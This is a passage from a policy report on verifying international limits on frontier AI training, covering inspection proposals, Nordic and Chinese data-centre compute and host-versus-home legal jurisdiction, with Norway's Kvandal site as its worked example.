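A government that holds back its own AI companies takes a risk if other governments don't do the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. In September UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that isolated, unverifiable voluntary pauses wouldn't solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN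 chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Honest governments would benefit from inspection too. If the United States kept to a limit but couldn't prove it, China might assume the worst and start a secret project. Microsoft's records wouldn't be sufficient proof, because Microsoft would be one of the companies under suspicion.

People in other countries also have a stake, since a dangerous model trained at Kvandal could harm them. An international body could give their governments a say in the rules and access to the inspection findings.

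The case for international inspection is weaker if one country can control frontier AI alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that international cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through export controls and very secure storage of its models. The United States could then rely on domestic law, at least for a while. But a six-month lead isn't much, and smuggling already weakens the export controls.

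### A ban with permanent inspectors

The strictest of the main proposals is the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades.

The agreement would sort new training runs by size:

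- Above 10²⁴ calculations, it would ban them.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval, and inspectors would check that they used only approved methods.
- Below 10²², developers could go ahead without approval or monitoring.

Companies could keep running existing models, so Kvandal could still serve chatbot users. But it couldn't train a new frontier model, because a training run of 10²⁶ calculations is a hundred times the limit. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, four times the limit.

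An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. The council would at first include only the United States and China, but other powerful states could join later. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. The United States and China would also carry out their own checks.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at a third of their peak speed would take about three years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, so a cluster that small couldn't do much. Norway's register would miss many larger clusters, because internal data centres only have to register if they reach 0.5 MW, which is enough electricity for about 250 H100s.

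To find the chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reports, power data, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors could also demand to visit a suspicious site.

The agreement would also restrict some AI research. Better algorithms have historically cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ calculations could match one of today's 10²⁶ runs in a little over four years, and the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about two chips within two years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues say they don't like restricting research but see no alternative. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would make compliance easier to check through interviews and whistleblowers.

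If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take stronger steps to disrupt its project.

### An agency for AI like the one for nuclear energy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an International AI Agency along the same lines. It would help countries share the benefits of AI, set safeguards and monitor whether countries followed them.

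Under this plan, national regulators would do most of the work. Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run (the usual threshold is 10²⁶ calculations) and might later need its approval. Auditors of the largest data centres would get anonymised reports of how operators used the chips. The international agency would align these national systems, then monitor them, and pilot its own data-centre inspections only in its last phase.

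Belfield would back this up with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries couldn't import the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules. This is quite a strong incentive. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

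This would be easier for Norway to accept than the draft agreement because Nkom would remain the main inspector. But the international agency needs national rules to certify, and some of those Belfield hoped to build on no longer exist, including the American reporting rules for frontier training runs under Executive Order 14110.

One weakness of the nuclear model is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the United States or China to accept inspections, because it recognises both as nuclear-weapon states. An AI agency would need to inspect those two countries more than any others.

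### How inspectors could check what chips do

A nuclear inspector can sometimes find traces of enriched uranium long after someone has produced it. A forbidden training run leaves no such trace on the chips, so somebody has to record the computing as it happens or check the operator's records.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divided the problem in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing an operator declares is what it claims to be, and that there isn't any undeclared computing, whether at a known site or a hidden one. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 18 experts and proposed six largely independent layers of checks:

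1. Security features in the chips keep a trustworthy record of what they run.
2. Network taps, devices on the cables between chips, copy the traffic so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work.
3. Sensors measure things like power use, to check that the declared work adds up to everything the site did.
4. Whistleblower programmes protect and reward staff who report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
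6. Intelligence agencies carry out their own investigations.

A full version of any one layer of verification could in principle verify an agreement by itself. If several are used, a cheat has to defeat all of them. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies need little new technology, but their usefulness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the chip features and devices until researchers make substantial progress.

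Scher and Thiergart emphasise basic physical access, arguing that inspectors inside a building can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. They would also rather track chips than search for secret data centres, since few companies make the chips and one training run can be spread across many sites.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who inspects | What the host country must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
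| Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Training runs, groups of more than 16 H100e, some AI research | Inspectors under a US-China council, plus both countries' own checks | Chip declarations, permanent access, limits on researchers |
| Six layers (Baker and colleagues) | Nothing itself; it can check many rules on models, data and code | States, using devices that both sides have vetted | Permission to install devices, protection for whistleblowers |
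| Survey of mechanisms (Scher and Thiergart) | Nothing itself; a cap on large training runs is one test case | International inspectors | Entry, chip counts, cameras |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | Frontier training without national oversight, and chip imports by countries that lack it | National regulators, then the agency | A law that meets the agency's standards |

The six-layer scheme could work well for spotting frontier training and still miss some of the smaller runs that the draft agreement bans. Baker and colleagues designed its checks for computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at a third of their peak speed would do nearly 7 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is nearly seven times what the agreement allows.

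### What Kvandal would have to accept

Suppose Norway joined an agreement like this after Nscale had installed its 30,000 or so Rubin chips.

Nordscale, Nscale and the tenant (probably Microsoft) would first have to declare the number and type of chips at the site, their serial numbers, how they connect to each other, and what they run. Each company would provide part of this information. They could do so today, but Norway would need a new rule to require it.

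Inspectors would then check the declaration by counting racks, which is quick. With 72 chips in each rack, they would find about 420 racks. They could also open a random sample to check the chips inside. If 1% of the chips were missing, checking 300 at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of noticing. But that 1% would be about 300 chips, which could do 10²⁴ calculations in a week running at a third of their peak speed. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would probably want to check every chip once and then seal the racks.

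Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips don't leave. At Kvandal, the inspectors could point them at the doors and loading bays, where they wouldn't record anyone's screen. The inspectors would need to count the chips again after every new delivery. Cameras and counts are also possible today.

How often inspectors would need to return depends on the limit. At the same speed, a frontier run would take Kvandal almost a week, but a run of 10²⁴ calculations would take about 95 minutes. Monthly visits would be unlikely to catch a violation that short, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have ongoing physical access at first.

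International inspection needn't cost much. Keeping two inspectors on site at all hours takes about nine people working 37.5 hours a week, before holidays. If each cost $250,000 a year, the total would be about $2.3 million, or less than 0.5% of what the 100 MW site in the earlier example writes off on equipment.

Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing, and most of the research still to be done is on this problem. One method is compute accounting. Microsoft would log every job, and inspectors would check that the logged jobs left too little chip time for a violation. In a 30-day month, 30,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁶ calculations would use 22% of them, which would be hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ would use only 0.2%, so the logs would have to be extremely accurate to rule it out.

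The logs could also be false. To test them, inspectors could take a copy of a model saved partway through training, repeat the next few steps with the declared code and data, and see if they got the same result. They would need a separate cluster that every side trusted not to leak anything, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

A simpler option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. This would slow training but not a chatbot, whose answers are only text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast links within each group and very slow ones between groups. Operators could probably do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. The restriction would work well against frontier training, but it wouldn't be enough to enforce the ban, because one rack of 72 Rubin chips could do 10²⁴ calculations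 by itself in about four weeks.

Kvandal might eventually have to accept devices next to its chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that compares a chip's memory with the declared job, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed suitable network taps and tamper-proof cases among the things researchers had to develop.

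Inspectors could start interviewing staff immediately, but Nordscale's technicians at Kvandal might not know much about the computing. The engineers who choose what to train probably work for the tenant in the United States, so inspectors would need access to them there.

Norway would also need a way to act on the findings, because it has limited powers over sites already in operation. If inspectors reported a violation, somebody would have to cut off the tenant's access or the site's power, and a treaty would need to specify who would do so and how quickly.

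### Where diplomacy stands

Northern countries have done a lot to put verification on the diplomatic agenda. On 21 September 2026 Norway and Finland led a joint statement, published in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries.

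The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Companies that signed it promised to disclose their models' known risks, support independent testing where appropriate, and build ways to shut their models down, including during training. Signatories also agreed to share information about serious incidents. The text leaves oversight to national authorities and does not cover data centre inspections.

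Governments have published slightly different versions of the Paris declaration on AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification in a list of urgent priorities, but the Canadian one leaves it out. Canada may have published an earlier draft, and one word in a list commits governments to little.

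*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign the Paris Call, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. It also reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks effective means of enforcement.

On 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, Guterres called for a multilateral framework within a year to manage AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his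 successor will have to do most of the work of persuading governments.

In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions inspections or limits on training.

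| Country | September call | Paris Call | UN call of 23 November | US-China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Led it | Signed | No public list of backers | Not a party |
| Finland | Led it | Signed | No public list of backers | Not a party |
| Sweden | Not on the launch list | Not on the published lists | No public list of backers | Not a party |
| Iceland | Signed | Not on the published lists | No public list of backers | Not a party |
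| Canada | Signed | Signed | No public list of backers | Not a party |
| China | Not on the launch list | Did not sign | No public list of backers | Party |

Norway, Finland, Iceland and Canada would probably support Guterres's request, since their leaders had made a similar one two months earlier. Sweden's position is less clear.

Kvandal's host country, Nscale's home country and both possible tenants, Microsoft and OpenAI, have all signed the Paris Call. Finland, which hosts the Hamina site, has also signed, but Google and the United States haven't. If governments wanted to try inspections at a northern site, Kvandal would be more promising than Hamina.

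### Secrecy, sovereignty and feasibility

AI companies would worry most about theft. The files that make up a frontier model can be worth billions of dollars, and a Chinese inspector at Kvandal would be a few metres from them. Inspection could make the world less safe if it helped someone steal a dangerous model.

The risk of an inspection depends a lot on the type of check. Counting chips, filming doors and slowing down connections don't require anyone to see a model, but repeating part of a training run does, so it needs a secure cluster that every side trusts. Baker and colleagues also suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and vetting every device thoroughly. A treaty could let countries reject particular inspectors, as the IAEA's rules do. These measures would help, though the most revealing checks would still be the riskiest.

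Norway might also object to letting foreign inspectors into a building on its territory under rules that the United States and China could change without it. The usual reply is that Norway already accepts nuclear inspections and its prime minister signed the call to explore an institution for verification. That is a good answer to people who object to all inspections, but it doesn't justify the US-China council. Belfield's agency would leave more of the work to Norway, although Norway would still lose access to advanced chips if the agency refused to certify its rules.

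A government that tracks chips and AI researchers could also use that information to abuse its power at home. Scher and colleagues accept this, but they argue that superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom much more. Their argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is a real prospect.

The strongest objection to international inspection is that the two countries that matter most haven't agreed to it. Scher and colleagues say the political will doesn't exist. The United States seems to prefer a lighter approach. In September, President Trump had AI executives sign an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

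Political will can change quickly after a scare, as Baker and colleagues argue from the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow later inspected each other's missile sites despite trusting each other very little. But new inspection technology takes years to develop, so a sudden agreement would have to rely on counts, cameras, interviews and resident inspectors. Those methods could probably enforce a limit near 10²⁶ calculations at a declared site like Kvandal, but they couldn't reliably enforce one at 10²⁴ and would do little to find a hidden site.

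Norway could test how well international inspections work without waiting for a treaty. Baker and colleagues recommend voluntary pilot programmes. If Nscale and its tenant agreed, Norway could invite foreign inspectors to count the chips at Kvandal and install cameras at the doors. China might not trust the results, but the pilot would show how much inspectors can learn without seeing a company's secrets.

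## How much frontier compute stands in cold regions, and who uses it

What these oversight schemes could achieve in the north depends on how much AI computing is there. A strict Norwegian law or a team of inspectors at Kvandal would have little effect on AI development if nearly all frontier compute were in Texas and Ohio.

Northern Europe probably has between 2% and 4% of the world's AI compute, in sites far smaller than the biggest American ones. Companies have announced many times more capacity than they have built. Inner Mongolia matters more to China, which has one of its largest AI data centres there and is building another big one.

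### What is running and what companies have announced

The table shows the main sites as of early December 2026, although the latest satellite pictures of some are from spring or summer.

| Site | Operator | Tenant | Running now | Planned | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Øvrebø, southern Norway | CoreWeave | Possibly OpenAI | 42 MW, 51,000 H100e | No increase projected | Running since about July 2025 |
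| Kvandal, northern Norway | Nscale | Microsoft, with OpenAI as its customer | Nothing as of July | 92 MW and 265,000 H100e at first, 230 MW for the full campus | Under construction |
| Mäntsälä, Finland | Nebius | Unclear | 75 MW | Unclear | Existing site |
| Lappeenranta, Finland | Nebius | Unclear | Nothing | 310 MW | First capacity due in 2027 |
| Borlänge, Sweden | EcoDataCenter | Mistral | Nothing known | 250 MW, later 600 MW | Under construction since September 2025 |
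| Keflavik and Blönduós, Iceland | Nscale or its partners | Unclear | No figure | No figure | On Nscale's list of sites |
| Two projects in Canada | Unclear | Unclear | Nothing known | 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW | Announced |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | Probably many | 170 MW, 81,000 H100e | 351 MW and 141,000 H100e in early 2028 | Running and growing |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Nothing known | At least 160,000 chips, or about 78,000 H100e | Under construction |

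The power figures for Øvrebø, Kvandal's first stage and Horinger are Epoch AI's estimates of IT power. The others come from announcements by developers, who often don't make clear whether they mean IT power or total power.

According to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026), the American neocloud CoreWeave owns the chips at the Øvrebø site and seems to lease the whole building from the Norwegian company Bulk Infrastructure. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI uses the chips, but calls this speculative. If the guess is right, the United States has a claim over both CoreWeave and OpenAI, which is simpler than the situation at Kvandal.

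In Finland, Converge Digest lists the two sites of Nebius, another neocloud, and a 500 MW campus that Pure DC plans at Seinäjoki. It also lists projects that may have little to do with frontier AI. Microsoft is building several cloud data centres near Helsinki, and TikTok is spending €1 billion on a site that starts at 50 MW. According to Fortune (2026), TikTok's Finnish expansion is part of a programme to keep European users' data in Europe. Adding up the capacity of all Finnish data centres would therefore overstate the country's AI compute.

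Sweden also has large sites planned. Blackridge Research's *Top Upcoming Data Centers in Sweden 2026* lists a 300 MW site that the investment firm Brookfield has announced at Strängnäs and a 200 MW site that atNorth is planning at Långsele. The Borlänge site is further along, and Kritik Bakis' *The Data Centers Have Arrived at the Edge of the Arctic Circle* reports that the French AI developer Mistral has taken a $1.4 billion lease there. These lists aren't official inventories, and the *Swedish data center tracker* warns that its entries are interpretations of news reports and press releases.

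There are fewer public figures for Iceland and Canada. Nscale's *AI Infrastructure* lists two sites in Iceland but does not give their capacity. The two Canadian projects have only been announced, and they may not be in Quebec.

The first phases planned at Kvandal, Lappeenranta, Seinäjoki, Borlänge, Strängnäs and Långsele add up to about 1,790 MW, about 15 times the 117 MW now at Øvrebø and Mäntsälä. Other Nordic data centres also run AI, so the true ratio is lower, but announced capacity is still a poor guide to what a regulator would find today.

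### How Narvik changed tenants

The Kvandal project changed a lot between its announcement and the first chip. On 31 July 2025, Nscale (2025) presented it as Stargate Norway, OpenAI's first data-centre project in Europe. The plan was to install 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. The campus would have 230 MW of capacity, and the partners hoped to add 290 MW later.

Nscale and Aker committed about $1 billion to a first phase of 20 MW, less than a tenth of the planned 230 MW. They would build the rest as they signed up customers. OpenAI expressed interest in being an early customer and taking more capacity over time, but that statement was not a lease.

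Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported on 15 April that OpenAI and Nscale had held talks about the site but hadn't signed an agreement. Microsoft, which had already committed $6.2 billion to the site, agreed to rent 30,000 additional Rubin chips there.

OpenAI had paused a similar project with Nscale in Britain a week earlier, blaming regulation and energy prices. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on whether the same concerns applied in Norway, where energy is cheaper. Ownership had also changed, with Aker becoming Nscale's largest shareholder when Nscale took over their joint venture.

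OpenAI didn't leave Narvik altogether. It told ITPro that it was going ahead with its plans in Norway and would get computing there through Microsoft. In June, *Inside the AI Boom's Arctic Outpost* (Perrigo, 2026) described the site as serving Microsoft and "its customer, OpenAI". So the September news stories that named different tenants may both have been partly right.

The buildings weren't ready by the summer. In satellite pictures from 5 July, Epoch AI saw what looked like a complete cooling system on only the first of three buildings. Nscale's original plan had been to install more than 100,000 GPUs in Narvik alone, but Converge Digest describes a March 2026 plan to spread that many across several European sites.

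Epoch AI's projection of 265,000 H100e seems to be based on Rubin chips filling the first 92 MW at Kvandal. But the 30,000 Rubins are additional to Microsoft's earlier order, so older chips from that order might arrive first. Globaia (2026), a copy of Epoch AI's site data from September, lists a Melbourne data centre that gets about 46,500 H100e from 41 MW using Blackwell chips, Nvidia's previous generation. At that rate, 92 MW at Kvandal would provide about 104,000 H100e, or two-fifths of the projection.

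### What a new tenant means for an overseer

In April, Microsoft became Nscale's customer at Kvandal, which changed who would decide what the chips compute. An inspector outside the site would have noticed nothing, because the buildings, the grid connection and the British company in charge stayed the same.

If Norway had issued a licence based on the July 2025 announcement, the licence would have named the wrong tenant within nine months. Norway could avoid this by requiring the operator to report each new lease. The change of tenant also put Microsoft between Nscale and the AI developer. If OpenAI had rented the chips directly, Nscale would have known which AI developer was using them. Now Nscale knows that Microsoft is renting them, but only Microsoft may know whether a given job is its own, OpenAI's or someone else's. Microsoft can also move customers on and off the chips without announcing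 it.

Both tenants are American, so the United States kept its claim. If Nscale had found a French tenant like Mistral instead, much of that claim would have passed to France. Such changes of tenant could become common in the Nordic countries. A neocloud that loses a customer has to find another, and according to research by the property firm CBRE, cited by Kritik Bakis, neoclouds account for most of the growth in capacity there.

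The host country can also lose promised benefits when the tenant changes. The July 2025 plan offered Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access to the computing. To guarantee that access under a new tenant, Norway would have to write it into a licence.

A government can't tell who uses a data centre from its location alone. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes this point about its own country rankings, because customers can rent many of the systems remotely. Chip ownership doesn't identify the users either. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier AI developers use chips that belong to other companies.

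*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares dozens of countries by the AI supply-chain activities on their territory and the activities of companies based there. Switzerland has one activity on its territory and nine by its companies, while Vietnam has four on its territory and one by its companies. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind gives a government control by itself. At Kvandal, Norway is in a position like Vietnam's, with more activity on its territory than by its own companies.

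### Compared with the largest American sites

The largest AI data centre in the world is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. It has 29 times the compute of the Øvrebø site. The next table compares Epoch AI's five largest sites by compute with three northern ones. The last column shows how long each site would take to complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations at a third of its peak speed.

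| Site | IT power | H100e | Time for a 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 29 hours |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 41 hours |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 2.1 days |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 2.3 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 2.3 days |
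| Kvandal, as projected | 92 MW | 265,000 | 6.6 days |
| Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 22 days |
| Øvrebø | 42 MW | 51,000 | 34 days |

Even Kvandal, if it reaches its projected size, would have less than a fifth of Colossus 2's compute. Øvrebø has about half the capacity of the leading data centres in mid-2024, so it isn't a frontier training site by today's standards, though it could still serve frontier models to users.

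These comparisons leave out a lot of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's database tracks 99 data centres with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Sites missing from the database are probably not spread evenly across regions. Epoch AI mainly includes data centres that opened in 2024 or later, so it could leave out an older campus like Google's at Hamina. It also says that sites below 100 MW may add up to a significant amount of compute, and many operating Nordic sites are that small. However, it accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States, which should reduce the gap.

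In the September data, the sites Epoch AI tracked had 13.9 million H100e in total. Øvrebø had 0.4% of that, and Horinger had 0.6%.

### Which countries have the compute

Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records show roughly how many go to each country and can fill some of the gaps in a list of data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, including Malaysia, Japan, the Gulf states and all of Europe.

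The American share is still growing. It was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

Customs records show where chips arrive, but some chips are later moved to another country. Epoch AI found a pattern in trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. Such onward movement is probably less common for chips shipped to Norway or Finland.

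The most useful estimate for Europe is Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which puts Europe's share at roughly 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025, with most of that in the Nordic countries. Europe 2031 is an online scenario about Europe's future with AI, and the forecast names no author or organisation. Its authors seem to want Europe to build more, since the scenario presents an ambitious European compute policy as a success, but they explain their assumptions and built a database of European AI data centres of 10 MW or more.

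The 5% estimate of Europe's share may be a little high. Europe 2031 expects Europe to have around 2 GW by the end of 2026. It puts the world total at about 30 GW at the start of that year, growing about 2.2 times a year. The total would then be about 66 GW by the end of the year, and Europe's share would be about 3%. If Europe has 3–5% of world compute and most of it is in the Nordic countries, their share is probably between 2% and 4%.

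The share could be even lower. An earlier draft of the forecast by Europe 2031 cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which assumes that the United States has 87% of AI compute in 2026 and China 11%, leaving 2% for all other countries. That's hard to reconcile with the customs data, unless the group counts chips by owner rather than location.

The United States' share of compute looks larger when counted by owner. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of their chips are in other countries. The study of 775 data-centre projects suggested that American companies run about half of the computing outside the United States.

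China's share depends even more on the measure. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI. China has about 10% of the compute by location, but its share by number of chips is higher, at 18%, because its chips are slower on average. A treaty that limited each country's number of chips would therefore be much harder on China than one that limited computing power, measured in H100e.

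### China's cold-climate compute

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, near Hohhot, is one of the largest in China by AI compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) traces the site's growth from satellite pictures. In June 2025, it had one building running, with computing power equivalent to 19,000 Nvidia H100 chips (19,000 H100e). That rose to 41,000 H100e by May 2026 and 81,000 by August. Another building should bring the total to 104,000 by late December.

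The site has four times the IT power of Øvrebø but only 1.6 times the compute, because Huawei's Ascend chips are less efficient than Nvidia's. Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, in the neighbouring province of Hebei, gets even less compute per megawatt, with 169 MW and only 32,000 H100e. It uses Nvidia's H20 chips, which Nvidia made slower to comply with US export controls.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) calculate that Horinger has roughly 7% of Colossus 2's compute, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. The 7% fits the December projection better than the August figure, which would give 5.5%. They think the site probably serves many kinds of users. Huawei equips it with servers it designed mainly for training and running large models, so much of the campus is probably for AI.

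Horinger is a significant site for China, though. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into the country by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total compute. That implies a total of about 2 million H100e, and Horinger's current capacity equals 4% of that. No Nordic site's capacity is close to 4% of American compute.

The AI developer DeepSeek is building its own data centre in Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports, from people familiar with the plan, that it will install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI expects the next building at Horinger to use the same chip. Its projection for that building is about 76,000 chips, 37,000 H100e and 135 MW, so each chip counts as about half an H100. At the same ratios, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would provide about 78,000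 H100e and need about 280 MW.

Other reports describe a much bigger project. Gerke, in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, calls the cluster gigawatt-scale. Park (2026), in *DeepSeek’s 1GW Ulanqab Pivot Signals China’s Sovereign Compute Escalation*, places it in Ulanqab and expects part of it to start running in late 2027 or early 2028. That article appears to be AI-generated, so its details need checking. If the site reaches a gigawatt of IT power, DeepSeek either plans to add far more than 160,000 chips or has secured power well ahead of its needs. A gigawatt of the same chips would provide about 270,000 H100e, almost exactly what Epoch AI projects for 92 MW at Kvandal.

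Park also repeats an American allegation that DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips at a site it already has in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek denies it, and Nvidia has said it has seen no evidence of smuggled hardware. If the allegation is true, counting only Huawei chips would understate the region's compute.

Ulanqab has other large data centres. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reported in August that the Chinese company Envision had finished what it calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility there. "Single-unit" is a vague term, so the facility's size is hard to judge without a figure for its power or chips.

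### Are northern sites marginal?

A sceptic could accept these figures and conclude that overseeing data centres in northern Europe isn't worth much effort. A developer that can use Abilene or Colossus 2 has little reason to train its best model at Øvrebø, where a run of 10²⁶ calculations would take more than a month. If the next generation of models needs ten times as much computation, training one would take almost a year at Øvrebø and 12 days at Colossus 2. The gap is likely to widen, since the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and most of it goes to the United States.

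Supporters of northern oversight can point to building plans. Europe 2031 projects that European capacity will grow from 2 GW to almost 21 GW by 2031, with 9% of it in Norway. That would give Norway about 1.9 GW, one and a half times the IT power of Colossus 2 today.

This reply is fairly weak. Europe 2031 projects that the world will have 373 GW by then, so Norway's share would be 0.5%. It also projects that European capacity will shift south, with France holding 37% of it. And the forecast assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced, which is optimistic after what happened at Narvik. The Nordic countries could build a lot and still have a smaller share of the world's compute than they have now.

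The argument is stronger for compute that serves users. A company doesn't need one of the world's five largest data centres to run a frontier model, and distance from users matters little for most uses. At a tenth of its peak speed, Øvrebø could produce about 100,000 chatbot answers a second, enough to answer everyone in Norway about once a minute. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, need far more computing per request, so demand for such sites could grow quickly.

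Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its total compute grew 2.6 times. The comparison measures how well new chips suit running agents, not how many chips are used for it, so it doesn't show what share of northern compute serves users. But Microsoft sells AI services to customers all over Europe, and it probably uses Kvandal for some of them. An overseer concerned with how people use AI, for instance to break into computer systems, would have good reason to want records from there.

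A site can be small by world standards and still be big enough to matter for a limit on training. If governments restricted runs of 10²⁶ calculations but inspected only American sites, a developer could complete a restricted run at Øvrebø in five weeks or at Kvandal in one. Under the draft agreement's much lower limit of 10²⁴, a banned run at Øvrebø would take a little over eight hours.

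## Which government prevails when host and home law conflict

Norway and the United States could share oversight of Kvandal, but they could also give the companies there conflicting orders. The United States might demand records that European law forbids a company to hand over, or Norway might order a company to stop a training run that the United States wants finished.

In a dispute over records, the company will usually obey whichever government can hurt it most, which for an American company is usually the United States. In a dispute over whether to stop a computing run, the government that wants to stop it has the advantage, because the run needs both the developer's cooperation and Norway's electricity.

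### The Microsoft Ireland case

In 2013 US federal agents got a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer whose account they linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft found that the emails were in its Dublin data centre and asked the court to cancel that part of the warrant. The court refused and held the company in contempt. According to Justia's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), an appeals court overturned both decisions, ruling that the law behind the warrant didn't apply abroad.

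The US government argued that Microsoft could use its offices in America to retrieve the emails, so no agent had to act in Ireland. The Washington Legal Foundation, which backed Microsoft, in effect made the host country's case by arguing that the United States should have asked the Irish government for help (WLF's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018)). Ireland could then have applied its own law, and perhaps refused.

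The Supreme Court took the case, but in March 2018, before it ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which made the location of the data irrelevant. The agents got a new warrant under the Act, and the US Supreme Court (2018) declared the old dispute moot without deciding who was right. The Act settled the question for American courts but not for Irish ones.

### What a US order can demand

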